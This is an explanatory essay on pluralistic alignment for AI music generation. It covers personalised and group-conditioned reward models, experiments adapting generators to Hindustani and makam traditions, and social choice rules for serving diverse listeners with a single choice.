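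It is easy to slide from "this is better" to "this is what people should get". The key in the barrel proved Sancho's kinsmen right about the wine, but it gave them no say over whether their neighbours drank it. To get from the expert's verdict to the listener's playlist, we need a further premise, such as that the listener wants the best example of its kind or has asked for help in learning. Levinson gives listeners a reason to try what critics recommend, but the decision is still theirs. (Whether a community may restrict the use of its music is a political question, and superior hearing doesn't settle it.)

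Suppose someone asks a music service for the raga Darbari Kanada to help them fall asleep. The service generates two clips, one that follows the raga closely and one that holds the third note steady and adds a soft beat. Three senior sitar players prefer the first clip, and the user prefers the second. The players are right that the second is poor Darbari, and the user is right about which one is more soothing. The service can give the user the second clip, but should describe it as music inspired by Darbari. This label matters most for a beginner, who has no other way of knowing that the clip departs from the raga.

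## How can a model learn several tastes instead of one?

A pooled reward gives each clip one score, so it can't rank one version of the raga Darbari first for a sitar player and another first for someone trying to fall asleep. To do that, a reward model needs information about the listener. Using this information is one part of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to reflect several sets of values or preferences instead of one average.

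### Three responses to "a wedding song"

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism for chatbots, but the definitions also work for music.

| Form | Definition | Response to the prompt "a wedding song" |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers the whole range of reasonable answers | Several clips, such as a bhangra track, a klezmer hora, a highlife song and a soul ballad |
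| Steerable | Faithfully follows a chosen perspective | Bhangra for a couple who say they want a Punjabi wedding |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a particular population would | One clip, but over thousands of requests the styles appear as often as people would choose them |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A chatbot can fit several views into one answer, but a song that blended bhangra, klezmer and soul might not suit anyone's wedding, so the generator would have to offer separate clips, which take time to hear. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, but a threshold of 1% would exclude the wedding music of a community that made up half a percent of those polled.

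Distributional pluralism preserves variety but does not necessarily give people what they want. In the earlier wedding music example, 70% of listeners choose style X nine times in ten and the other 30% choose Y nine times in ten, so X gets 66% of all choices. If the generator produces X 66% of the time for every listener, the style matches the listener's choice in 63% of cases for the majority and 37% for the minority. If the generator instead received each listener's group as an input and always produced that group's favourite style, both figures would be 90%.

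Steering is the most useful form of pluralism for someone who wants one song. Matching a population's tastes makes more sense when a developer knows nothing about the users or wants to simulate how a population would choose. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) adds that any claim of pluralism should specify whose preferences count as the reference. For example, a generator could match the tastes of people in Turkey without matching those of people who grew up with makam, many of whom live elsewhere.

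### Telling the model the listener's group

The simplest change to the standard method is to give the reward model one more input. The score in a group-conditioned reward model depends on the prompt *c*, the clip and the listener's group *g*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid c,g) = \sigma\big(r(A,c,g) - r(B,c,g)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and training works as before. A developer can train a separate network for each group or one network that takes the group label as input. With one network, every group benefits from what the model learns about faults like unwanted distortion.

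The developer needs a label for every rater and enough preference pairs from every group, which small groups may not supply. Suppose a community has judged X against Y only 20 times and chosen X twice. To reduce the effect of chance, the developer could add 20 hypothetical judgements, split according to the pooled share of 66% for X. This raises the community's estimated share for X from 10% to 38%. With 200 real judgements and the same 10% share, the estimate would be 15%. The correction therefore also makes a small community with unusual taste look more like everyone else.

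When a tradition has little data of its own, borrowing from a related tradition may work better than borrowing from all of them. *CultureMERT* (2025) reports that an audio model given extra training on Carnatic music, from southern India, also performed well on Hindustani music and Turkish makam. The paper tested how well the model represents recordings, so it doesn't show that listeners from these traditions like the same clips.

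Labels can also encourage stereotyping. A model that conditions on nationality would treat a metal fan in Ankara as an average Turkish listener, even though tastes within a country vary widely. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe, and suggest considering several attributes together.

A person's musical history would be a more relevant label. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) proposes measuring "prior musical experience", meaning the music someone has heard and their experience of playing, composing or studying it. To illustrate, it assumes that a 25-year-old born in 2000 has been exposed to music from 1950 onwards, including their parents' and grandparents' music. Asking people what music they grew up with would be safer than inferring it from their age.

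### Finding groups without labels

Developers often have no labels, or have labels that they don't trust. A mixture model assumes instead that there are *K* tastes, each with its own reward *r*ₖ, and that a share πₖ of raters has taste *k*. If a rater makes *n* choices and prefers clip *A*ⱼ to clip *B*ⱼ each time, the probability of the whole set is:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_k(A_j) - r_k(B_j)\big)$$

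Training alternates between estimating which taste each rater probably has and refitting each taste's reward, giving most weight to the raters who probably share that taste. In the wedding example, a new rater has a 30% chance of belonging to the group that prefers Y. That chance rises to 79% if they choose Y once, and to 97% if they choose it again in a second pair.

This works only if the developer records which choices came from the same person, because the developer can't tell from a 66% share of anonymous choices whether tastes conflict.

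The developer also has to choose *K*, the number of tastes. A model with two tastes will force a small third group into one of them. The groups it finds don't have to be cultural. One might be people listening on good headphones and another people on phone speakers, who can barely hear the bass.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture to let the strength of a preference vary from one choice to another, but everyone still leans towards the same answer. It therefore can't represent one group that loves X and another that loves Y.

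### Inferring an individual's taste

Tastes may not fall into a few distinct groups. Latent-variable models describe each person with a set of hidden numbers, *z*, inferred from that person's choices. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a network called an encoder reads a person's past choices *D* and outputs a probability distribution over *z*. The reward model then scores each clip using the prompt and a value of *z* drawn from that distribution. Training maximises:

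$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\log P(D \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation measures how well *z* predicts the person's choices. The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution *q* close to a shared prior *p*, which limits how much a few choices can shift the estimate of a person's taste. The model doesn't need retraining for a new listener, because the encoder can estimate *z* from their choices. That estimate may be poor if nobody in the training data had a similar history.

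PAL, a method that Daiwei Chen and colleagues published the same year, represents each person's taste as an ideal point on a map and predicts that they will prefer whichever clip is closer to it. Each ideal point is that person's own mix of a few prototype points that everyone shares, so the model has less to learn about each person.

One ideal point may not be enough for someone who loves both death metal and lullabies, because the point halfway between them might be soft rock. A variant of PAL lets the ideal point change with the prompt, so this listener could have one for the gym and another for bedtime.

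### Shared components with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, propose a simpler method based on recommender systems. LoRe stands for low-rank reward modelling. It learns a small number of reward components that everyone shares and a set of weights for each person. Listener *i*'s score for clip *x* is:

$$r_i(x,c) = w_{i1}R_1(x,c) + w_{i2}R_2(x,c) + \cdots + w_{iB}R_B(x,c)$$

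The weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to one. Training fits the components *R* and the weights together, using everyone's choices. It averages the error over each person's choices before adding these averages across people, so someone who judged 500 pairs counts no more than someone who judged ten.

Suppose there are two components. One gives high scores for a strong dance beat, and the other for ornamented singing. (Real components come without names, and may be hard to describe.) Maya, who mostly cares about the beat, has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while Deniz, who mostly cares about the singing, has weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

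| | Dance beat | Ornamented singing | Maya's score | Deniz's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Clip B | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Maya's score for clip A is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. That is 2.5 points higher than her score for B, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose A 92% of the time. Deniz's score for B is one point higher than for A, so the model predicts that Deniz will choose B 73% of the time. If both judged the pair equally often, they would choose A about 60% of the time overall, and a model trained on their pooled choices would rank A first for both.

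For a new listener, LoRe keeps the components fixed and learns only the weights. A single choice can still mislead it, because if a third listener picks clip B once, the best fit puts all the weight on singing and none on the beat. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies a similar method to images, adds a penalty when fitting the weights. Its components are five existing scorers, for qualities such as colour and fit to the caption. A music developer could similarly combine SongEval's scorer with TuneJury. However, weights can't express a preference for something the components don't detect. If no component detects how a singer shapes the third note of Darbari, the model can't learn that a listener cares about it.

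The rule against negative weights also limits what the model can represent. Suppose one component rewards clean studio sound. For a punk fan who dislikes that sound, the model can set the component's weight to zero, but it can represent the dislike only if another component rewards rougher recordings.

### Personalised music in practice

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAG-Agent*, personalised generated music by writing better prompts, without training a reward model or changing the generator. Each of 100 participants from several countries supplied ten favourite songs and a profile with details such as age, occupation, cultural background and personality type. An AI model used eight of the songs and the profile to write a summary of the person's taste, including styles to avoid. The system then turned the summary into instructions for a generator such as Suno.

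Fifty participants later rated generated albums from 1 to 5, without knowing that the researchers had customised any of them.

| How the system wrote the prompt | Musicality | Personal liking |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| Directly from songs and profile | 4.42 | 4.12 |
| From a written summary of taste | 4.40 | 4.76 |

Liking rose by more than a point while musicality hardly changed, so a developer who measured only musicality would have concluded that personalisation had almost no effect.

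Mao and colleagues also developed an automatic consistency score. An AI model uses a person's songs and profile to describe their taste on six dimensions, such as energy and unconventionality. In a separate run without that information, a model describes the generated album on the same dimensions, and the score measures how well the two descriptions match. The score correlated with liking at 0.64 and with musicality at −0.16. With 50 participants, the true correlation with liking could plausibly be from about 0.44 to 0.78, so the score is a useful but rough substitute for asking people.

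The score is a poor way to detect stereotyping. In a test with 25 participants, prompts based only on profiles scored 0.61, and prompts based only on favourite songs scored 0.60. The score's description of each person also draws on the profile, so these results don't show that demographic details reveal as much about taste as eight favourite songs do. If the AI associates 60-year-old accountants with soft rock, it may rate a soft rock album as consistent with such a person's taste even if that person dislikes it. The team collected no human ratings in this test.

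Suno launched a commercial feature of this kind, My Taste, in March 2026 (*Introducing v5.5*, 2026). It learns a user's favourite genres, moods and references, and uses them to expand the style description in a prompt. According to Suno's *My Taste* help page, the feature is on by default, but users can edit it or turn it off. Suno also lets people train a personalised version of its generator on at least six tracks from their own catalogue.

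### Adapting the generator to a tradition

Personalised prompts and rewards don't help much if the generator can't make the music a listener wants. In *Music for All*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tried to make two public generators, MusicGen and Mustango, better at Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam. They inserted adapters, small networks that learn from new recordings while the rest of the model stays fixed. The adapters had 2 million parameters, about 0.1% of each generator's size. The team trained separate adapters for each tradition, using 19 hours of Hindustani music and 97 hours of makam.

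Two keen listeners for each tradition, none of them professional musicians, compared ten-second clips. For Hindustani music, the adapted Mustango ranked first overall, but the adapted MusicGen ranked last, below its original version. For makam, adaptation made Mustango clearly worse. It improved MusicGen slightly overall but made it worse on prompts that combined makam's modes, rhythms and instruments in new ways. Mehta and colleagues concluded that the adapters had not helped with makam, even though it had five times as many hours of training music.

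On a common automatic measure of distance from real recordings, the adapted Mustango's makam improved from 8.65 to 2.57, but listeners ranked it below the original model's. A developer who relied on that measure would have released the version that listeners ranked lower.

Two listeners per tradition is a very small panel, and ten seconds is short for judging a complicated rhythm. The two Hindustani listeners' agreement about rhythm was only about 0.2, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A lack of recordings wasn't the limit, at least for Hindustani music, since a follow-up paper, *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation* (2025), used 209 hours of it for training.

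However, the adapted Mustango was the worst of the four models on prompts that mixed Hindustani music with other genres. In *Identifying bias in generative music models*, published by the team's university, MBZUAI, Mehta explains that the models began to forget what they had learned before adaptation. A service could switch on an adapter only for requests in its tradition, but someone who wants makam with an electronic beat needs the old and new abilities together.

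### Personalised rewards for text

Most tests of personalised reward models use text, so they can't show how well the methods work for music. PRISM, a common test, is a dataset of chatbot conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly in two experiments, one by Bose and colleagues and one from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the first, "known" people had supplied choices for the main training, while "new" people supplied only about four choices each afterwards.

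| Method | Bose and colleagues, known people | Bose and colleagues, new people | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 56.7% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | – |
| P-GenRM | – | – | 65.3% |

Zhang and colleagues used a harder selection from PRISM, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the others. Even so, the pooled model beat VPL and PAL for new people in both experiments, which suggests that learning about individuals from very little data can be worse than treating everyone alike.

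LoRe avoided this problem on PRISM, where it beat pooling by ten points for new people. On summaries of Reddit posts, it led by only 66.7% to 64.3%, even though each new person supplied 50 choices. These results make LoRe a good candidate for music, but they don't show how many choices a music listener would have to make.

P-GenRM uses a language model to describe a person's preferences from three of their past choices. It then writes weighted criteria for the current question and scores the answers against them. Because the criteria can change with the question, the model can account for someone who likes concise recommendations but detailed philosophical discussion.

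To check that P-GenRM didn't work only for majority tastes, Zhang and colleagues divided the data into clusters of similar preferences and gave each cluster equal weight. P-GenRM's accuracy averaged 65.2%, against 56–63% for the other methods, and ranged from 58% to 75% in individual clusters. The clusters were based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of people's preferences, not on country, age or any other social label, so the results don't show how well it served a particular community.

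A version for music would need an AI model that can judge audio reliably. Audio models disagree over K-pop songs, which suggests that judging audio may be harder than judging text.

### Group or individual?

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much different facts about a person help a language model predict their choices. Without any personal information, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model was right 52.0% of the time. Demographic details raised this to 53.0%, and past choices raised it to 56.2%. The pattern was similar for a 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 54.0%, 54.2% and 57.1% in the same three conditions.

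Similar people's preferences helped when added to the person's own. P-GenRM reached 66.7% when it averaged 16 scores based on the person's own preferences, 68.1% when it added scores based on eight similar people, and 57.7% when it used only the similar people.

Groups could matter more in music, where growing up with a tradition affects what people notice. Standard demographic details such as age or religion are poor evidence of which tradition someone grew up with, so labeling people by musical tradition might be more informative than the labels in these text experiments.

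A developer can have a model guess a listener's taste from their group, then let the listener's own choices override that guess. Suppose 80% of people in a community prefer style Y, the rest prefer style X, and everyone chooses their preferred style nine times in ten. Before a new member makes any choices, the model gives them an 80% chance of preferring Y. That chance falls to 31% after they choose X once and to 5% after they choose it twice.

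Wu and Bodhwani think explicit labels are easiest to defend when used to define and audit a group, rather than as evidence of what all its members believe. This suggests that a service should let listeners volunteer some information about the groups they belong to, even if it personalises only from each listener's choices. Otherwise, it can't find out whether personalisation works worse for people who grew up with makam.

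### Learning about new listeners

A new user may not want to judge 30 pairs before hearing a song, so each comparison should reveal as much as possible. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026) describes a system in which a language model generates three hypotheses about what a person values in music. It composes a piece to test each one, and the person ranks the pieces. This could reveal more than random pairs, since a preference between two clips that differ only in their singing can be attributed to the singing.

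A model can also learn from behaviour that the service already records. *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training* (2025) combines users' ratings with how long they listened. Listening time is easy to collect but can be misleading, because a song may play to the end while the listener is busy with something else. In *MuChator*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that more than 90% of listening time on Douyin Music, a large Chinese platform, happens with the app in the background.

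All of these methods raise privacy concerns. Mao and colleagues withheld their raw data because someone might identify participants from their favourite songs and profiles. LoRe could reduce the risk by storing only a few weights for each person and discarding the choices used to learn them. But Greenberg's team found that musical taste is linked to personality in many countries, so even those weights might reveal something about the listener. People should be able to use a generator without a profile, and to delete their profile if they change their mind.

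### Confinement to past taste

A personalised reward can narrow what someone hears more than a pooled one does, because the differences between its scores are often larger. Maya's reward scores clip A 2.5 points higher than clip B. If the original generator produces music like A and music like B equally often, and the developer tunes it to her reward with β at 0.5, 99.3% of the output will resemble A. With the pooled reward for Maya and Deniz, the figure would be 69%. Maya chooses B over A 8% of the time, but after personalised tuning only about one song in 150 would resemble B.

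The developer could use a larger β for personalised rewards, or set aside a fixed share of suggestions for music outside the person's usual taste. Letting people say what they want also helps. Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) describes a feature that lets eligible Premium subscribers tell Spotify what they want to hear next. MuChator, which recommends existing songs in response to requests in everyday language, has one reward for matching the request and another for matching the listener's preferences. If the request reward has enough weight, someone who has played only techno for years can ask for a lullaby and get one that doesn't sound like techno.

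### Testing a culture-conditioned reward model

As of early December 2026, no published reward model seems to take the listener's musical culture as an input, although a company may use one privately. Neither the reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* nor Kim and colleagues' TuneJury has an input for the listener's background. Kader and Karmaker recommend training a music scorer with experts from various cultures. That would make the pool of judges more diverse, but the model still wouldn't have each judge's background as an input.

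To test such a model, researchers could recruit people from four musical backgrounds and have them all judge the same preference pairs, including pairs from one another's traditions. They should keep some listeners out of training, because a method can do well with known people and badly with new ones, as PAL did. Each new listener could supply 0, 3, 10 or 30 choices before the model predicts another 40. Thirty new listeners from each background would give 1,200 predictions per group. The margin of error would be about three percentage points if all the choices were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because each person makes many choices.

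Researchers should compare a model trained with group labels to a pooled model trained on the same preference pairs, and to a copy trained with the labels randomly shuffled. If the copy does just as well, the labels aren't responsible for any improvement over the pooled model.

Evaluations need to report results for each group, because overall accuracy can hide a failure to predict a minority's choices, as in the wedding example. Similarly, Imai and colleagues found that a chatbot trained by DPO tended to fit the preferences of smaller education groups less well than average.

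A perfect overall match can hide even larger errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures between the groups still matches the overall figure of 50%. In music, it would steer each group towards the other's favourite style.

Even if the reward predicts new listeners' choices between existing clips, a generator tuned on it might exploit its mistakes, so those listeners should return to judge new music. Researchers often use AI judges instead, but Bose and colleagues warn that these tend to favour dominant preferences. Each person could hear four clips without knowing their source: one tuned for them, one tuned for someone else with the same musical background, one tuned for someone with a different background, and one tuned on the pooled reward. If people like the first two clips equally,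 and more than the other two, the service can condition on musical background and has little reason to keep a personal history. If they prefer only the clip tuned for them, knowing their background isn't enough.

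## How should preferences be combined when one choice must serve everyone?

Even a service that learns each listener's taste sometimes has to make one choice for everyone. A new user who types "something romantic" has no history, so the service needs a default. A café or a wedding plays one song at a time to everyone in the room. A public leaderboard gives generators a single ranking, and a developer who can afford 20 more raters must choose which musical traditions those raters should know.

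Asking the user helps with vague prompts. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI systems ask for clarification when a prompt omits something important, and warn that common tests can penalise this because they score a single reply. But someone who has never heard of makam can't say whether they want it, and a café can't ask every customer.

### Majority, average and worst-off

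Suppose a service needs one default for the prompt "a Turkish love song". It can use a Western-tuned version, with the pitches of a piano, or a makam-tuned version, with the intervals of Turkish classical music. Assume for now that we can measure how much each listener values a version, from 0 to 1, and compare these values between people.

| | Western-tuned | Makam-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of listeners | 1.0 | 0.9 |
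| Value to the other 40% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Share of votes | **60%** | 40% |
| Mean value | 0.60 | **0.94** |
| Value to the worst-off group | 0 | **0.9** |

A majority vote picks the Western tuning, which is worth 0.1 more than the makam tuning to the 60% but 0 to the other 40%. A developer who maximises average value would choose the makam tuning, because its mean is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94, compared with 0.6 for the Western tuning. A developer who follows the max-min rule, which picks the option whose worst-off group does best, would also choose the makam tuning.

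Max-min looks much less attractive when the worst-off group is tiny and has little at stake. Suppose 1% of listeners value version A at 0.5 and version B at 0.4, while the other 99% value A at 0.55 and B at 1.0. Max-min picks A because the 1% are worse off under either version and prefer A. Among 100 listeners, one gains 0.1 from choosing A over B, and the other 99 lose a total of 44.55. The mean value is 0.55 for A and 0.99 for B, so averaging would pick B, as would a majority vote.

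Maximizing the mean can be harsh in the opposite direction. If a change gives 99% of listeners a barely noticeable gain of 0.02 each but takes a full point, their entire score, from the remaining 1%, the mean still rises.

A compromise is to choose the option with the highest Nash welfare, economists' term for the product of the values people assign to it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but the product is higher for the first option. It is also higher for the makam tuning and version B in the examples above. However, a single zero makes the product zero, and in a large population almost any song will be worthless to somebody.

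### What preference pairs leave out

Preference pairs don't record these values, as the wedding example showed, but they provide some information about them because people tend to choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose listeners follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the difference in score between two versions is their difference in value multiplied by *s*. The higher *s* is, the more reliably listeners choose the version they value more. With *s* at 10, the 60% pick the Western tuning only 73% of the time, the others almost never pick it, and it wins 44% of all choices. With *s* at 20, it wins 53%, so the winner changes even though the listeners' values haven't. A developer who doesn't know *s* can't infer the values from the choices. *s* may also differ between people, since a careful listener on good headphones will choose more consistently than a distracted one who cares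 just as much.

Knowing *s* wouldn't be enough either. Halpern and colleagues explain that the share of choices each option receives would reliably identify the one with the highest average value only if the probability of a choice rose linearly with the difference in value, which it doesn't in the Bradley–Terry model.

Another problem with max-min is that it compares how well off people are, while a person's choices depend only on the differences between their values for the options. If we add one point to both of the 40%'s values in the tuning example, they value the Western tuning at 1.0 and the makam tuning at 2.0, and they still make the same choices. But the lowest value any group gets is now 1.0 from the Western tuning and 0.9 from the makam tuning, so max-min switches to the Western tuning. The mean still favours the makam tuning by 0.34, because the extra point raises both options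 equally.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) generalize this. They assume several types of user, each with its own reward function, and ask which ways of combining the rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits users' choices. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does, which rules out both max-min and Nash welfare. They treat the plain average as the natural choice because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

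Developers could ask for ratings instead of choices, but the usual correction for response styles assumes that nobody cares about music more than anyone else. Ratings also invite exaggeration. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine two people who rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third who thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 0, the average drops from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they think is right. The median stays at 6, so they would have no reason to exaggerate if developers used medians.

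### Linking a rater's choices

Shirali and colleagues confirm that anonymous choices can't reveal the average reward, but show that knowing which choices came from the same rater helps. Suppose two clips each win half the time. If everyone is indifferent, a rater who judges the pair again will give the same answer about half the time. If half the raters choose one clip nine times in ten and the rest choose the other just as often, raters will repeat their answer 82% of the time. Shirali's team uses patterns like this to correct DPO for disagreement between raters.

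A developer who has a judgement from every type of user on every pair can in principle find the generator that is best on average. But when there are more than three types, any DPO-like method that is guaranteed to find it must discard every pair on which the types disagree. To waste less data, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the pairs. A developer with a group-conditioned reward model already has most of what this requires.

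They tested whether richer labels help, using a chatbot with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous choices matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on labels that all three types agreed on. The gain is useful, but real listeners' tastes are harder to identify than a preference for length.

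### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) built max-min into training. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single pooled reward model predicted both groups' choices fairly well. When one group was ten times larger than the other, accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the tuned model's answers over the original model's.

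| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled reward, A ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Max-min helped group B without hurting group A. However, the paper describes the users behind the max-min model as evenly split, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. The test used 50 prompts, so a gap of eight points is about four prompts.

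The groups' wishes may also have been easier to reconcile than musical tastes. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But a song can't use both piano tuning and makam tuning for the same note. Separately fitted reward models also have no common zero point, so which group counts as worst-off depends partly on how the developer aligns the models' scales.

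### How much average value can be lost?

If the goal is the highest average value, a method that learns from choices can fall short because choices reveal that value imperfectly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the shortfall with distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers. In the tuning example, a method that picks the Western version has a distortion of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6.

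Their analysis assumes that every user values each option between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same *s*. It considers one prompt at a time and unlimited comparisons. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It trains the generator so that listeners prefer its outputs to those of any rival generator at least half the time, without giving each clip a score. If listeners prefer style X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the generator learns to produce a mixture of all three, because any single style would lose to another.

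| *s* | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper limit for a pooled reward without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Adding a KL penalty can make the worst case for a pooled reward far worse, especially if raters compared clips that were very different from those the generator usually makes. Nash learning has the same guarantee with or without the penalty.

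These are worst cases, and the ratios can make small losses look large. To reach a distortion of 5, Gölz and colleagues' construction needs something like 1% of listeners to value one clip at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 99% to value that clip at 0 and everything else at 0.002. With *s* at 10, every clip wins half its comparisons, so nobody can identify the one with the highest average. But that clip averages only 0.01 and the others 0.002, so picking the wrong one loses 0.008 points per listener.

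Nash learning doesn't solve the problem in the tuning example either. With *s* at 20 and only two options, it picks the Western version because that version wins most comparisons. The resulting distortion of 1.6 is well below the guaranteed maximum of 10.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use people's ratings of four coffees to estimate how much is lost when one choice must serve everyone. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on other people's ratings. With Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture of coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could vary the mixture by group cut this to 1.08. The ratings reflect real differences in taste, though for coffee rather than music, and the loss from a single choice was noticeable but not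 enormous.

### Leaderboards and near-copies

Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits one Bradley–Terry model to all its users' votes. The top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it, and the order may depend on which chatbots the site pairs most often. A music leaderboard that used this method would have the same problems.

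Adding a near-copy of a song can also change the result, much as adding styles Z and W did in the wedding example. Suppose 60% of listeners prefer the Western-tuned song to the makam-tuned one, and the developer adds a second makam version that everyone likes slightly less than the first. Assume people always choose the version they prefer. The Western song wins 60% of its comparisons. The better makam song wins 40% against the Western song and 100% against its near-copy, or 70% on average, so it now has the highest Borda count and a pooled reward ranks it first.

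This happens to help the makam listeners, but a generator trained mostly on pop is more likely to produce near-copies of pop songs. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options that resemble many others. The developer must then decide when two clips count as similar, and a network trained on pop might treat two different makams as copies.

### The case for social choice theory

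Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect this to make systems fairer, more widely accepted and less likely to overlook important considerations. The theory also helps developers avoid known mistakes. An and Du (2026) add in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers often build voting rules into training without examining whether the rules are good.

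The theory can't identify one correct rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two, which the near-copy example violates. Conitzer and colleagues show how much the choice of rule can matter with an election of 23 voters, retold here with songs:

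| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Song C wins if each voter gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice. Song A wins if we eliminate C, the song with the fewest first-place votes, and pass its supporters' votes to their next choice. Song B wins if we compare the songs in pairs and ignore the narrowest majority, which is A's lead of 12 to 11 over B. A developer who saw the votes before choosing the rule could make any of the three songs win.

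### Gabriel's case for fair procedures

The philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks that how people choose the rule matters as much as the rule itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that we should look for principles people can accept as fair despite their disagreements, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Reasonable people hold different values, and even someone who knew the true theory couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, so building in one doctrine would impose it on people who reject it.

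People with different values may support the same principle for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, a makam teacher and a pop fan might both want a service to label retuned music, the teacher out of respect for the tradition and the fan because they dislike misleading descriptions.

Another approach, also from Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position. Gabriel thinks this could lead them to give priority to the worst-off. In the tuning example, someone who might turn out to be any of the listeners would probably choose the makam version, accepting a possible loss of a tenth of a point to avoid a 40% chance of getting nothing. But with versions A and B, only an extremely cautious person would give up 0.45 in 99 cases out of 100 to gain 0.1 in the other.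 The veil therefore supports concern for people who would lose a lot, but it doesn't always support max-min.

The third approach is to combine people's views directly. Gabriel doubts that an AI can do this well by continually adding up preferences, since these are often inconsistent and a total doesn't show how benefits are distributed. He is more hopeful about discussion and voting on general principles, because people will have endorsed the result. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) likewise argue that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes and that developers can justify to the people affected.

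One objection is that choosing a default love song doesn't require an elaborate democratic process. Gabriel himself says that less powerful AI may not need democratic legitimacy. For music, a simpler procedure may be enough. A service could show a randomly selected panel of listeners cases like the two above, ask which rule they would accept, and publish their answer before calculating the results.

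### Who is in the electorate?

All these rules require deciding whose preferences to count. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, and suggest selecting a representative sample when asking them all is impractical. A company might prefer to count only its paying users, who fund the service and suffer when its defaults are bad.

Counting only users is a problem because the company's earlier choices affected who they are. If a service always plays the Western tuning, listeners who value it at 0 will leave. The company will then find little demand for makam in its next survey, and the default will look justified. Counting potential listeners avoids this, but the company has to find people who don't use its product and estimate what they would like if it were better. It could start with people who tried the service and left.

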